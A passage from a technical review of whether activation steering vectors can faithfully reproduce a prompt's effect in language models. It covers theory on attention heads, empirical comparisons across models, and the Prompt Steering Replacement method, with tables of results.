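The animal questions have no such comparison with the prompted teacher. The correlation of 0.752 is between steered and fine-tuned models, so it could be high even if both differed a lot from the prompted model. A higher rate of naming the animal isn't necessarily a better match either. When Blank and colleagues steered too strongly, the model named the animal even when they asked for its *least* favourite. This spillover would have looked like success on the usual questions. They added questions to detect it, and for Llama and OLMo they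 reported the highest preference rate at which the model named the animal in under 10% of answers to those added questions.

One-word answers leave out much of what the prompt asks for. The cat prompt also tells the model to "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." A prompted model might bring cats into a recipe or an explanation of gravity, and one-word answers can't show whether the steered model does the same. An average rate also doesn't show whether the steered model names cats on the same questions as the prompted one.

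### Level on familiar inputs, apart on new ones

Dubiński and colleagues tested more cleanly how a vector's performance changes with the input. They set a language model the arbitrary task of predicting the four numbers that a small, randomly initialised neural network would output when given four whole numbers. They trained one steering vector directly on labelled examples. They also fine-tuned a model by subliminal learning, using only unrelated text and word probabilities from a teacher model that had learned the task.

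On new whole-number inputs, the vector and the fine-tuned model did about equally well. The researchers then either added 0.5 to every input, which put the inputs between the values seen in training, or wrote the same numbers as English words. They ran a similar comparison on counting letters in a list of words, using training examples with answers from 0 to 10. Scores for the first task are $R^2$, the share of variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average.

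| Test | Steering vector | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Network outputs, whole-number inputs | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Network outputs, inputs shifted by 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Network outputs, inputs written as words | −0.13 | 0.16 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 48.8% | 59.8% |
| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

The shifted inputs are the most informative case because the two models started level, so a worse fit on familiar inputs can't explain the vector's larger drop. The vector also fell below a simple linear formula, which had scored 0.27 on the original inputs. The letter-counting result is less clear because the vector was already behind.

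Neither task involves copying a prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tried detailed instructions and up to 128 worked examples for the network task, and every prompt did worse than always answering with the average output. Their results concern what a vector can learn from labelled data, and a vector that copies a prompt might have different limits. The results still show that equal scores on familiar inputs are poor evidence of equal behaviour elsewhere.

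### Inputs on which a vector works in reverse

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024), described earlier, found that steering backfired on almost half the inputs of some datasets. To build each vector, the researchers had the model read multiple-choice questions once with the answer that showed a trait and once with the other answer, then averaged the difference in activations at the answer letter. They did not fit these vectors to imitate a prompt, so their results don't directly measure how closely a vector fitted that way matches its prompt. The results do show how unevenly one fixed vector can act.

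For each question, Tan and colleagues measured the model's leaning towards the trait as

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the trait, $y^-$ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and took the slope of $m$ against strength. A positive slope means that the vector works as intended, and a negative one means that it works in reverse.

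They did this for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and in some, such as one about preferring small immediate rewards to larger later ones, they formed two clusters. The mean slope could then be near zero even if hardly any inputs had a slope near zero, because the vector would help one cluster and harm the other.

Part of the variation came from the answer labels rather than the traits. In some datasets the vector worked better when the trait's answer was labelled A, and in others when it was labelled B. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the data used to compute the vectors, which is the usual remedy for such a bias, but the bias remained. Labels explained much of the variation in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

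They also applied the vectors under changed prompts. For a trait about surveillance, the system or user message might state "You believe you are being watched by humans." In some tests the two messages contradicted each other. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work well under the changed ones, with a rank correlation across datasets of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation measures how well the datasets kept their order but doesn't measure the size of the effects, which shrank on average, particularly for Qwen.

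Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. The relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen between the difference in behaviour and the success of transfer. If it holds more generally, it would make steering less useful, since people mostly steer a model to make it do something it wouldn't otherwise do.

### Warning signs in the fitting data

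Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), looked for properties of the fitting data that predict these reversals. It extends Braun and colleagues' comparison of seven prompt types, using 36 datasets of the same kind and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of activations and tested it on 500 other questions. Depending on the prompt type, the vectors shifted the model in the wrong direction on 29–43% of all test questions. The figure ranged from 3% to 50% across individual datasets.

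One useful predictor is how closely the individual differences agree in direction. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference for pair $i$ and $v$ their average. Braun compared the typical length of the differences with the length of the average:

$$M = \frac{\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert} \geq 1$$

$M$ is 1 if every difference points the same way. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which shortens $v$ and raises $M$. $M$ was around 2 for the datasets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst.

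These values imply a poor fit even in the good cases. If all the differences have the same length, subtracting $v$ from each leaves a fraction $1 - 1/M^2$ of their average squared length. That is 75% when $M$ is 2 and about 94% when $M$ is 4. On Heyman and Vandeputte's scale for activation error, both values would be closer to the plain model's error than to a perfect copy's. A vector can evidently shift most answers in the intended direction while reproducing little of the difference in activations.

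Braun's other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates activations for answers that show the trait from those for answers that don't. Braun measures this as the distance between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Datasets whose groups overlapped had smaller average effects and more reversals. Both findings are correlations across datasets, and Braun says they don't prove a cause.

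Some of the seven prompt types come closer to copying a prompt. For these, Braun put an instruction encouraging or discouraging the trait before each question, instead of attaching contrasting answers, and averaged the difference in activations at the end of the prompt. These differences agreed very closely, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the full-data vector (1 means the same direction). Yet the instruction vectors steered no more reliably than the others.

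Close agreement in the fitting data is therefore not enough. It may partly result from every pair containing the same two instructions, which would shift the activations similarly whether or not the shift affected the answer. The comparison may also have put the instruction vectors at a slight disadvantage, because the test questions used the format of the standard answer-based vectors. Braun scored all the vectors on whether they favoured the trait's answer, not on whether they matched the instructed model's answer.

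The vectors from different prompt types often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but their average effects were similar. A dataset that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with another, and many of the correlations exceeded 0.8. Agreement was much weaker on individual questions. The vector from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others, so it tended to help most on the questions where they helped least. Replacing one of these vectors with another could therefore leave the average score almost unchanged but change which users receive the intended answer.

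## Why a match at one input can fail at another

Dubiński and colleagues' vector did as well as a fine-tuned model on familiar inputs but worse on slightly different ones. Attention gives a reason to expect something similar when a vector replaces a prompt. A prompt token's contribution depends on which later token attends to it, so a shift that matches the contribution for one later token may be the wrong size for another. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) work out when shifting an existing token has exactly the same effect as adding a prompt token, and how quickly the two effects can diverge.

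### What a prompt token adds to an attention head

An attention head computes a query $q$ for the token it is updating, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every token $j$ it can read. If each key has $d$ entries, the head's output is

$$o(q) = \frac{\sum_j a_j(q)\, v_j}{\sum_j a_j(q)}, \qquad a_j(q) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

This is an average of the values, and a token's key determines how heavily its value counts for a given query. A prompt token $p$ adds one term to each sum, which is the same as mixing its value into the old output:

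$$o_{\text{prompt}}(q) = (1-\lambda)\, o(q) + \lambda\, v_p, \qquad \lambda = \frac{a_p(q)}{a_p(q) + \sum_j a_j(q)}$$

*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) derived this mixing for learned prefixes, trainable vectors placed before the input. The share $\lambda$ depends on the query, so the same prompt token can strongly affect one later token and barely affect another. The share also tends to fall as the context grows, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) notes that a prefix has little weight when the input is long relative to the prefix.

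Suppose an attention head's context is a single token with key 0 and value 0, and the prompt adds a token with key 1 and value 1. For a query $q$, the prompted output is $e^q/(1+e^q)$. Without the prompt token, the head attends only to the context token, so it outputs that token's value for every query. Steering can change this value, but the output still doesn't depend on $q$. If steering matches the prompt at $q=0$, the steered output is always 0.5. At $q=2$ the prompted output is 0.88, so the steered output is off by 0.38.

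A developer who fitted the constant to both queries would choose 0.69 and be off by 0.19 at each. The same weakness would then count as underfitting, but it looks like a failure to generalise when the constant is fitted only at $q=0$.

### One shifted token in place of two

When the context contains other tokens, the steered token also has to receive the right share of attention. Call the existing token $s$. Its shifted version has the same effect as $s$ and $p$ together if its new weight and value are

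$$a'_s = a_s + a_p, \qquad v'_s = \frac{a_s v_s + a_p v_p}{a_s + a_p}$$

It then adds the same amount as the pair to the top and bottom of the attention formula. The difficulty is that a single shift $r$ to the token's activation changes its key and its value at once. Let $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. Zhu and Zhu's theorem needs a direction $z$ that leaves the value alone ($W_V z = 0$) but changes the attention score for this query ($q \cdot W_K z \neq 0$). The shift is then

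$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_s + a_p}(h_p - h_s) + c\,z$$

where $h_s$ and $h_p$ are the two tokens' activations. The first term moves $s$ part of the way towards $p$, which gives the right value. The number $c$ then supplies whatever is missing from the weight. If such a $z$ exists, the match is exact. For a single head the requirement is usually easy to meet, because a value has far fewer entries than an activation and many directions leave it unchanged.

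A slightly larger example shows when the match survives. Ignore the factor $\sqrt{d}$ and let keys have two entries:

- A bystander token has key $(0,1)$ and value 0.
- The token to be steered has key $(0,0)$ and value 0.
- The prompt token has key $(1,0)$ and value 1.

For the query $(1,0)$ their weights are 1, 1 and 2.72, so the prompted output is 2.72/4.72, or 0.58. To match this, the steered token needs a weight of 3.72 and a value of 0.73, and a key of $(1.31, 0)$ gives it that weight. With the same key and value, other queries give the following outputs.

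| Query | Prompted output | Steered output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), used for fitting | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| (1, 3) | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| (2, 0) | 0.79 | 0.68 |

The match fails at $(2,0)$ but holds at $(1,3)$, even though moving to $(1,3)$ changes the output far more. At $(1,3)$, the bystander's weight rises from 1 to 20, which reduces the prompted and steered outputs equally. At $(2,0)$, the prompt token's weight relative to the steered token's original weight rises from 2.7 to 7.4. To match the prompt, the steered token would now need a value of 0.88 and a weight of 8.4, but its value is still 0.73 and its weight has grown to 13.8.

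### How far the match extends

Under Zhu and Zhu's transfer lemma, a change in the query preserves the match if it is orthogonal to both the key difference $k_p - k_s$ and the key shift $W_K r$ that steering adds. In the example, both vectors point along the first coordinate, so any change in the query's second coordinate preserves the match. In a head whose keys have 128 entries, the query changes that preserve the match would span at least 126 dimensions.

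The size of the harmless set doesn't show how often real queries stay inside it. The excluded directions determine how strongly the prompt token counts relative to the token replacing it. For an instruction to apply to only some parts of a conversation, the queries may have to vary along exactly those directions.

Outside the harmless set, the error has an upper limit that grows with distance. Let $\rho$ be the distance from the new query to the nearest query at which the lemma guarantees a match, and $D$ the largest distance between any two of the original values. Then

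$$\text{error} \leq \min\left\{ D,\; \frac{D\,\big(2\lVert k_p - k_s\rVert + \lVert W_K r\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt{d}}\,\rho \right\}$$

The 4 comes from the curve $e^q/(1+e^q)$, whose slope is at most 1/4. In the one-token example, where the steered token has no competitors, a tighter version of the limit gives $2 \times 1/4 = 0.5$ at $q=2$, while the actual error is 0.38. A large distance therefore allows a large error but does not guarantee one.

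The lemma changes only the query and holds the rest of the context fixed, so it applies when two later tokens attend to the same earlier text. A new user question also changes the keys and values, which changes the shift needed to imitate the prompt.

### Longer prompts and more heads

Steering can also match the prompt exactly for one query when the prompt has many tokens, or when steering adds the same shift at several positions. Together, the steered tokens must then supply the combined weight and average value of themselves and the prompt tokens. This match is harder to keep for a new query, because each independent difference among the keys of the steered and prompt tokens adds a direction along which the query must not change.

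With one steered token and a prompt of $m$ tokens, there can be up to $m+1$ such directions. A 20-token prompt could exclude 21 of 128 dimensions, and a 127-token prompt could exclude all of them, so that a match is guaranteed only at the original query. A prompt excludes fewer dimensions if its keys are similar to one another. Steering more positions can also exclude more dimensions, so applying a vector to every token may make the imitation more likely to fail at a new query.

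All this concerns a single head, and a real layer has many heads reading the same shifted activation. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads in which each could match the prompt with its own shift, but no shared shift works. Both heads have to output about −0.42. If steering moves the token's activation to $(-u,-v)$, this requires

$$\frac{u}{1+e^{v}} = \frac{v}{1+e^{u}} = 0.42$$

Cross-multiplying gives $u(1+e^u) = v(1+e^v)$. Both sides apply the same function, which is strictly increasing for positive numbers, so $u$ and $v$ must be equal. But $u/(1+e^u)$ is always below 0.37, so no solution exists. However, a layer combines its heads' outputs before passing them on, and Zhu and Zhu give another example in which two heads' errors cancel. Whether a layer can match the prompt therefore depends on its weights.

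The theorems also do not cover several layers at once. The proofs hold the queries, keys and values fixed, but a shift in an early layer changes them in later layers. Zhu and Zhu say they have not shown that prompting and steering are equivalent in free generation, where the replies may diverge.

### Measurements on a real model

The proofs leave out normalisation and the encoding of token positions, both of which real models use. Zhu and Zhu therefore measured the errors in OLMo 3 7B's actual attention computation on 100 examples. They fitted a shift to approximately match a four-token prompt, applying it to one input token and three generated tokens. They then changed the query, either only along the directions the lemma excludes or along random directions. The error was very small on the matching set and grew with distance from it.

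In further tests, the researchers lengthened the prompt while steering one token, or steered more tokens while keeping a one-token prompt. The number of harmless dimensions fell in both cases, and the error in the head's output tended to rise. The results agree with the theory, but the researchers chose the changes to the query themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how far the queries move when a user switches from pensions to cryptocurrency.

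*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with real changes of wording, though it edits weights instead of activations. Earlier, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) had proved in *Learning without training* that a specific change to the weights after an attention layer can exactly reproduce the effect of removed context. That change depends on the token being processed, and Mazzawi and colleagues looked for one change that would serve all tokens. They combined a difference in means with a matrix fitted by least squares, so their edit could respond to the input more flexibly than a vector alone.

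They used it to store a small dictionary that had been in the prompt of Gemma 3 1B, then asked for the entries. Some questions used the wordings from the fitting data, such as "the value of M["key"] is", and others used new ones, such as "what value corresponds to key". Accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Entries in the dictionary | Same wordings | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
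| 4 | 100 | 83.3 |
| 8 | 99 | 79.1 |
| 16 | 98 | 53.0 |
| 32 | 91 | 42.7 |

At 16 entries, the edited model was almost perfect on familiar wordings but wrong on nearly half of the questions with new wordings, so underfitting can't explain most of the loss. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting to particular prompt structures. They report that the prompted model was 100% accurate on the original wordings, but they don't report its accuracy on the new ones. Some of the new wordings may have been harder for that model too, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large drop.

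### Steering only the first tokens

A prompt comes before the reply and stays unchanged while the model writes. Zhu and Zhu therefore tried steering that stops early. Their method, Prefix Steering, applies an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the input and, in the longer version, at the first four tokens of the reply. After that, the model continues without intervention.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, had already found that a single early change can affect a whole reply. Just before generation, they altered the stored keys and values of one token, using average differences between prompts whose worked examples did or did not include reasoning. They used separate vectors for keys and values, so one shift did not have to serve both. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, this one-time change helped Llama-3.2-3B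 more than a prompt for step-by-step reasoning did. The model scored 74.3% unaided, 77.1% with the prompt and 79.3% with the altered cache. On the maths problems in GSM8K, the change barely helped Qwen2-0.5B, which scored 17.4% unaided, 24.9% with the prompt and 18.0% with the altered cache.

Zhu and Zhu tested four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks. Three were refusing harmful requests, writing positively and writing politely. The other two were giving the final answer to a maths problem in a fixed form, in plain text or inside the LaTeX command for a box. A language model judged whether each reply showed the target behaviour. The researchers measured general ability by accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro or on the maths problems. They used a separate tuning set to choose the steering layer and strength that produced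 the most target behaviour while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy.

Steering only one or five tokens often produced much of the same behaviour as steering throughout, and generally preserved more accuracy. In one case, the model was steered only at the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and it began its reply with "Sorry" and refused. Steering five tokens usually gave stronger control than steering one, but somewhat lower accuracy. Prompting did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, while steering did better on safety and plain-text answers.

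The maths tasks are the best evidence of a lasting effect. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens, and the judge accepted a reply only if its last line had the required form. A shift at the first token or first five tokens still affected that line after the model had written out its reasoning.

A stronger shift at one position can partly make up for steering fewer positions. Suppose full steering adds a vector at strength $\lambda$ to a set of tokens $S$. If the attention weights stayed the same, adding it only to token $j$ would have an identical effect on the head's output at strength

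$$\beta = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i(q)}{a_j(q)}$$

If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the token with a quarter requires four times the strength as steering both. In OLMo 3 7B, scaling the strength this way gave the lowest average error of the strengths tested when one steered token had to replace 128. But the right strength depends on the query, so a fixed strength can't be right everywhere. This is one reason to compute the strength for each token, as Heyman and Vandeputte do.

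### A steady score and a widening gap

A vector trained for a few early positions can match a prompt on short inputs. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that act on only the first two and last two tokens of the formatted prompt. In Gemma 2 2B, these tokens belong to the chat format, not the user's message. The researchers tested the vectors on AxBench, a benchmark that asks a model to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. Replies are scored from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The researchers then used the same scoring on maths problems preceded by five worked examples, a context of about 1,000 tokens.

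| Model | Short instructions: prompt / vector | Long maths context: prompt / vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.698 / 0.803 | 1.029 / 0.389 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.075 / 0.905 | 1.333 / 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.060 / 1.102 | 1.472 / 1.077 |

In the Gemma models, the vector lost much of its effect in the long context, as one would expect if four altered tokens have to compete with a thousand others, though the task changed along with the length. In Qwen, the vector's score hardly changed but the prompt's score rose, so tracking only the vector would not have revealed the gap between them.

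Bao and colleagues trained their vectors on replies that another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote to express the concept, so they never fitted them to the prompted model. They also trained vectors for use on every token. These pointed in very different directions from the four-token vectors, with cosine similarities below 0.25. The two kinds still scored fairly similarly on short instructions, much like Braun's vectors from different prompt types.

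### Why a lasting effect is weak evidence of a match

Prefix Steering wasn't a direct copy of a prompt either. For safety, sentiment and politeness, Zhu and Zhu computed the vectors from 100 sentences that showed the trait and 100 that did not. Only the two formatting vectors came from adding an instruction. That instruction came after the problem, while the prompted model in the comparison received it as a system message.

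They compared their safety vector in OLMo 3 7B with a shift fitted to match a safety prompt's attention output at the first generated token. The cosine similarities were positive at every layer they tested. The main text describes the two directions as highly correlated, but the appendix says only that they partly align. Partial alignment doesn't satisfy the conditions for an exact match.

The early shift might last because it changes some internal state that persists through the reply, or because the model reads its own words and an opening "Sorry" already favours a refusal. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. A further experiment could do so by removing the shift after the opening words and recomputing the activations from the text alone. If the refusal continued, the words would be enough to sustain it. Neither result would show that the model was following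 the path it would have taken with the prompt.

The judge's scores can't show this, because the judge gives each reply a single label. A steered model and a prompted model could format their answers the same way even if they reasoned quite differently or reached different answers. Where steering produced plain-text answers more often than the prompt did, the steered model must have complied on some problems where the prompted model failed to, so it didn't copy the prompted model faithfully there.

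## Prompt Steering Replacement: strength set token by token

Zhu and Zhu showed that a prompt token's effect depends on which later token attends to it, so a vector added at one fixed strength can't match a prompt at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte keep one direction per layer but compute a new strength for each token. They fit their rule, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), to the prompted model's activations, then measured how far the steered model's activations were from them.

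### Where a prompt acts

They first measured $\Delta_t$, the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, on replies that Llama-3.2-3B had written under an instruction to be sycophantic. The prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others, whereas a steering vector would give $\Delta_t$ the same length at every token. The effect was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could still turn towards or away from flattery. It also varied widely between tokens for other traits and models.

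The difference at a given layer includes the prompt's effects from all earlier layers. To isolate one layer's contribution, Heyman and Vandeputte gave that layer the prompted activations from the layer below, but replaced those of the prompt's tokens with unprompted ones. Measured this way, the prompt contributed almost nothing in some layers, except at the first few tokens of the question. These layers alternated with layers where the prompt contributed more.

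### One direction, many strengths

Two assumptions would reduce a prompt to a steering vector. One is that, in a given layer, the prompt moves every token's activation along the same direction $z$, so that $\Delta_t = c_t z$. The other is that $c_t$ is the same for every token, which the measurements contradict. Heyman and Vandeputte keep the single direction but assume only that the size of the shift can be computed from the token's activation before steering. Their rule is

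$$h'_t = h_t + \alpha\,\lambda(h_t)\,z, \qquad \lambda(h) = \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)$$

where fitting sets the vectors $w$ and $z$ and the number $b$, and $\alpha$ is an overall strength that the operator can change. The function $\max(0,\cdot)$, known as a ReLU, allows the rule to leave a token alone. With activations of 1,600 entries, as in GPT-2-XL, each steered layer has 3,201 numbers to fit.

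Suppose a prompt shifts four successive tokens by 0, 0, 4 and 0 along $z$. Applying a constant shift $c$ to every token leaves a squared error of $3c^2 + (4-c)^2$, which is smallest at $c = 1$, the average of the prompt's shifts. The error is then 12, compared with 16 without steering. This constant shifts three tokens that the prompt left unchanged and gives the third only a quarter of the correct shift. Raising $c$ to 4 corrects the third token but increases the total error to 48, three times the error without steering. If $w \cdot h + b$ equals −2, −1, 4 and −3 for the four tokens, the PSR rule produces shifts of 0, 0, 4 and 0, so the error is zero.

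Attention gives some reason to expect such a $w$ to exist. It compares a prompt token's key with a query computed from $h_t$, and $w$ can serve as the key. The analogy is imperfect because a token's share of attention can't exceed 1, while $\lambda$ has no upper limit.

If part of $\Delta_t$ points in a direction other than $z$, no choice of strengths can reproduce that part, and the student underfits. The rule may also fit the original questions well but give the wrong strengths on new ones. For example, a rule fitted on questions about shares could fail on questions about pensions if $w \cdot h + b$ is negative at the relevant tokens. The intervention would then do nothing at those tokens, even though the prompt would still affect them.

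### One layer or all of them

The single-layer version, S-PSR, has to reproduce the prompt's whole effect in one layer. Even if both of its assumptions held, it could match the prompt exactly only if the prompt had no further influence in later layers. The all-layer version, A-PSR, has its own $w$, $b$ and $z$ in every layer. Each layer computes its strengths from activations that earlier layers have already steered, so an error in an early layer can spread to later ones. Heyman and Vandeputte fit all the layers together to limit this.

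Heyman and Vandeputte tried two training objectives. One minimises the squared difference between the student's and teacher's activations, summed over the steered layer and every later layer. Including the later layers discourages shifts that match the teacher at the steered layer but make later activations harder to match. The other objective maximises the probability of the prompted model's reply and doesn't directly constrain the activations. With either objective, training could get stuck at a strength of zero for every token, where the ReLU's gradient is zero, so they added a penalty that applies when the strengths sum to less than 1 over the whole text. They dropped the penalty on AxBench because it lowered the scores there.

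They also fitted constant vectors with the same objectives, in one layer and in all layers. These comparisons separate the benefit of varying the strength from the benefit of a better objective or more layers.

### Fitting only to successful replies

A prompted model doesn't always do what its prompt asks. In the persona experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte had a language model score each of the teacher's replies for the trait and for coherence, and they discarded replies that scored below half on either. They filtered replies to checkable instructions in much the same way, using a program to decide whether each reply complied. In a summary for general readers, they explain that PSR can in principle outperform prompting on average because it learns from the cases where prompting works.

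Filtering the replies makes the student differ from its teacher by design. Suppose the prompted model obeys the instruction against investment advice in 80% of its replies to some question. Removing the other 20% and rescaling gives each remaining reply $y$ the probability $p(y)/0.8$. A student that learned this distribution perfectly would obey every time, and its KL divergence from the teacher would be $\log(1/0.8)$, or about 0.22 nats for the whole reply.

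The calculation applies to the likelihood objective. With the activation objective, the text comes only from successful replies, but the target at every token is the prompted model's activation. A student that matched those activations exactly would be as likely as the prompted model to turn towards a failure at the next token. Filtering affects this student mainly by determining the texts on which it has to match the activations well.

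The way $\alpha$ is set also pushes both kinds of student beyond the average prompted reply. During fitting, $\alpha$ equals the judge's score for the trait, so the student must use $\alpha = 0.6$ to match a reply that scores 0.6. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 after fitting then aims for the strength of a reply with a perfect score.

An operator may welcome a student that follows the instruction more reliably than the prompt did, but the filter removes replies that depart from the instruction, whether by mistake or for good reason. If a model under a sycophancy prompt declines to praise a user's dangerous plan, the judge will give the reply a low trait score, and the student will never learn from it.

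### Personas at equal coherence

For the persona tests, Heyman and Vandeputte used Persona Vectors, a framework by Chen and colleagues that generates questions and instructions for a given trait. It supplied 20 questions for fitting and 20 for evaluation, along with five instructions that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. The model wrote ten replies to each of the 100 combinations of an encouraging instruction and a fitting question, giving 1,000 replies per trait before filtering. Heyman and Vandeputte found these were enough without the replies written under the discouraging instructions.

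They tuned the method on apathy and humour and evaluated it on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Stronger steering can increase a trait while making the text less coherent, so they compared trait scores at the value of $\alpha$ where each student's average coherence equalled the prompted model's. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the three evaluation traits. All the interventions except the difference in means used the activation objective.

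| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fitted constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fitted constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength from token to token added 9 to 25 points when the intervention acted in one layer. When the intervention acted in every layer, varying the strength lowered the score for one Llama model, raised it for the other and made almost no difference for Qwen. Most of the improvement over older methods therefore came from steering more layers and fitting the vectors to the prompted activations.

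The all-layer PSR scored within about a point of the prompt on both Llama models. On Qwen it scored 12.3 points above the prompt, which is a success if the aim is to produce the trait. But its average was slightly further from the prompt's than that of the one-layer version, which scored 10.7 points below the prompt, so it was a slightly worse copy by that measure. The equal coherence isn't evidence of copying either, because the researchers chose $\alpha$ to produce it.

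These tests involve only a mild distribution shift, because the fitting and evaluation questions came from the same generator. Heyman and Vandeputte don't give trait scores for the fitting questions, so where the one-layer student fell short of the prompt, readers can't tell how much of the gap was already there on the fitting questions.

### Closer to the prompt than a paraphrase

The most direct evidence of copying comes from comparing activations. If $D_t$ is the shift that an intervention has produced by some layer, the relative error there is

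$$E_t = \frac{\lVert \Delta_t - D_t \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_t \rVert}$$

An error of 0 means a perfect copy of the prompted model, and an error of 1 means the copy is no closer to it than the plain model is. Heyman and Vandeputte averaged this error over replies that the prompted model had written to the evaluation questions. For comparison, they measured the error between two prompts with different instructions for the same trait.

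In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the sycophancy prompt with the all-layer PSR fitted to activations changed the activations from layer 10 onwards less than rewording the prompt did. Trends were similar for the other traits and models.

The comparison favours PSR somewhat, because its fitting data included all five instructions. The student never receives the instruction, so it tends to learn what the five have in common. Suppose each instruction's effect consists of a shared part plus an unrelated deviation with average squared length $s^2$. The average squared distance is then $2s^2$ between two instructions' effects, but only $0.8s^2$ between one instruction's effect and the average of all five. After taking square roots, a student that learned that average would have an error about 37% below the paraphrases' error. The result is still good evidence that the student learned the instructions'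 shared effect, but it is weaker evidence of how well PSR would copy the effect of a single prompt's exact wording.

The comparison is also teacher-forced and uses questions from the same generator as the fitting questions, so it doesn't measure how close the activations would be in the student's own replies or on an unrelated topic.

Single-layer interventions, by contrast, raised the error above 1 in the layer where they acted, so the activations there were further from the prompted ones than without steering. The error then fell below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that the model partly reverts to its usual processing after the disturbance. The constant shift of 4 in the earlier example shows how an error above 1 can arise, since a shift large enough for the important token is far too large for the rest.

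Constant vectors in every layer also achieved a low error in later layers, although each one shifted all tokens equally, apparently because the model redistributed their effect. In layers where these vectors and the all-layer PSR both produced activations close to the prompt's, their steering directions still had little in common. A developer therefore can't judge how well an intervention copies a prompt by looking at the direction of its vector.

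### Instructions that one direction can't reproduce

PSR did less well on IFEval's checkable instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte used 12 types of formatting instruction, such as writing in lower case or avoiding commas, and instructions to answer in one of 14 languages. They fixed $\alpha$ at 1. Five of the formatting types take an argument, such as the number of sections to include, so the researchers also reported results without them. The percentages of instructions followed, with PSR in all layers, were:

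| Model | All types: prompt | All types: PSR, likelihood | All types: PSR, activations | Without arguments: prompt | Without arguments: PSR, likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5 | 69.0 | 48.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 66.8 | 68.7 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 77.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 61.1 | 54.1 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.7 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 85.4 | 78.1 |

Instructions that take an argument, such as a number of sections, cause trouble because one intervention serves the whole type. "Include two sections" and "Ensure that your response is in 3 sections" belong to the same type, but the student receives only the rest of the request, which doesn't specify the number. The problem comes from how the researchers grouped the instructions, and a separate intervention for each number would avoid it. Leaving out the five types that take arguments reduced Gemma 2 9B's shortfall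 from 13.8 points to 7.3, so arguments explain only part of it.

Heyman and Vandeputte found another cause in the fitting itself. For several types of instruction, the activation error barely fell during training, which suggests that shifts along one direction per layer can't reproduce what the prompt does. They say that allowing several directions per layer might reduce this underfitting.

The likelihood objective produced higher instruction-following scores than the activation objective on all four models, the reverse of the persona results. It can increase compliance by changing the output in ways that differ from the prompt's internal effect. The gain was 20 points on Phi-3-mini but only 0.6 points on Gemma 2 9B, where its replies were also less coherent, averaging 82.3 compared with 95.1 for the activation objective and 94.8 for the prompt.

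The researchers fitted a new intervention for each type of instruction and each language, so these tests show that the fitting method applies to many instructions, but not that one intervention transfers between them. The student that answers in German, for example, had its own training examples and parameters, and the researchers didn't test it on avoiding commas. For the same reason, *DIAL*, which uses one adapter for many instructions, lists S-PSR among the methods that need a separate adapter for each concept.

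### More of the concept, less of the answer

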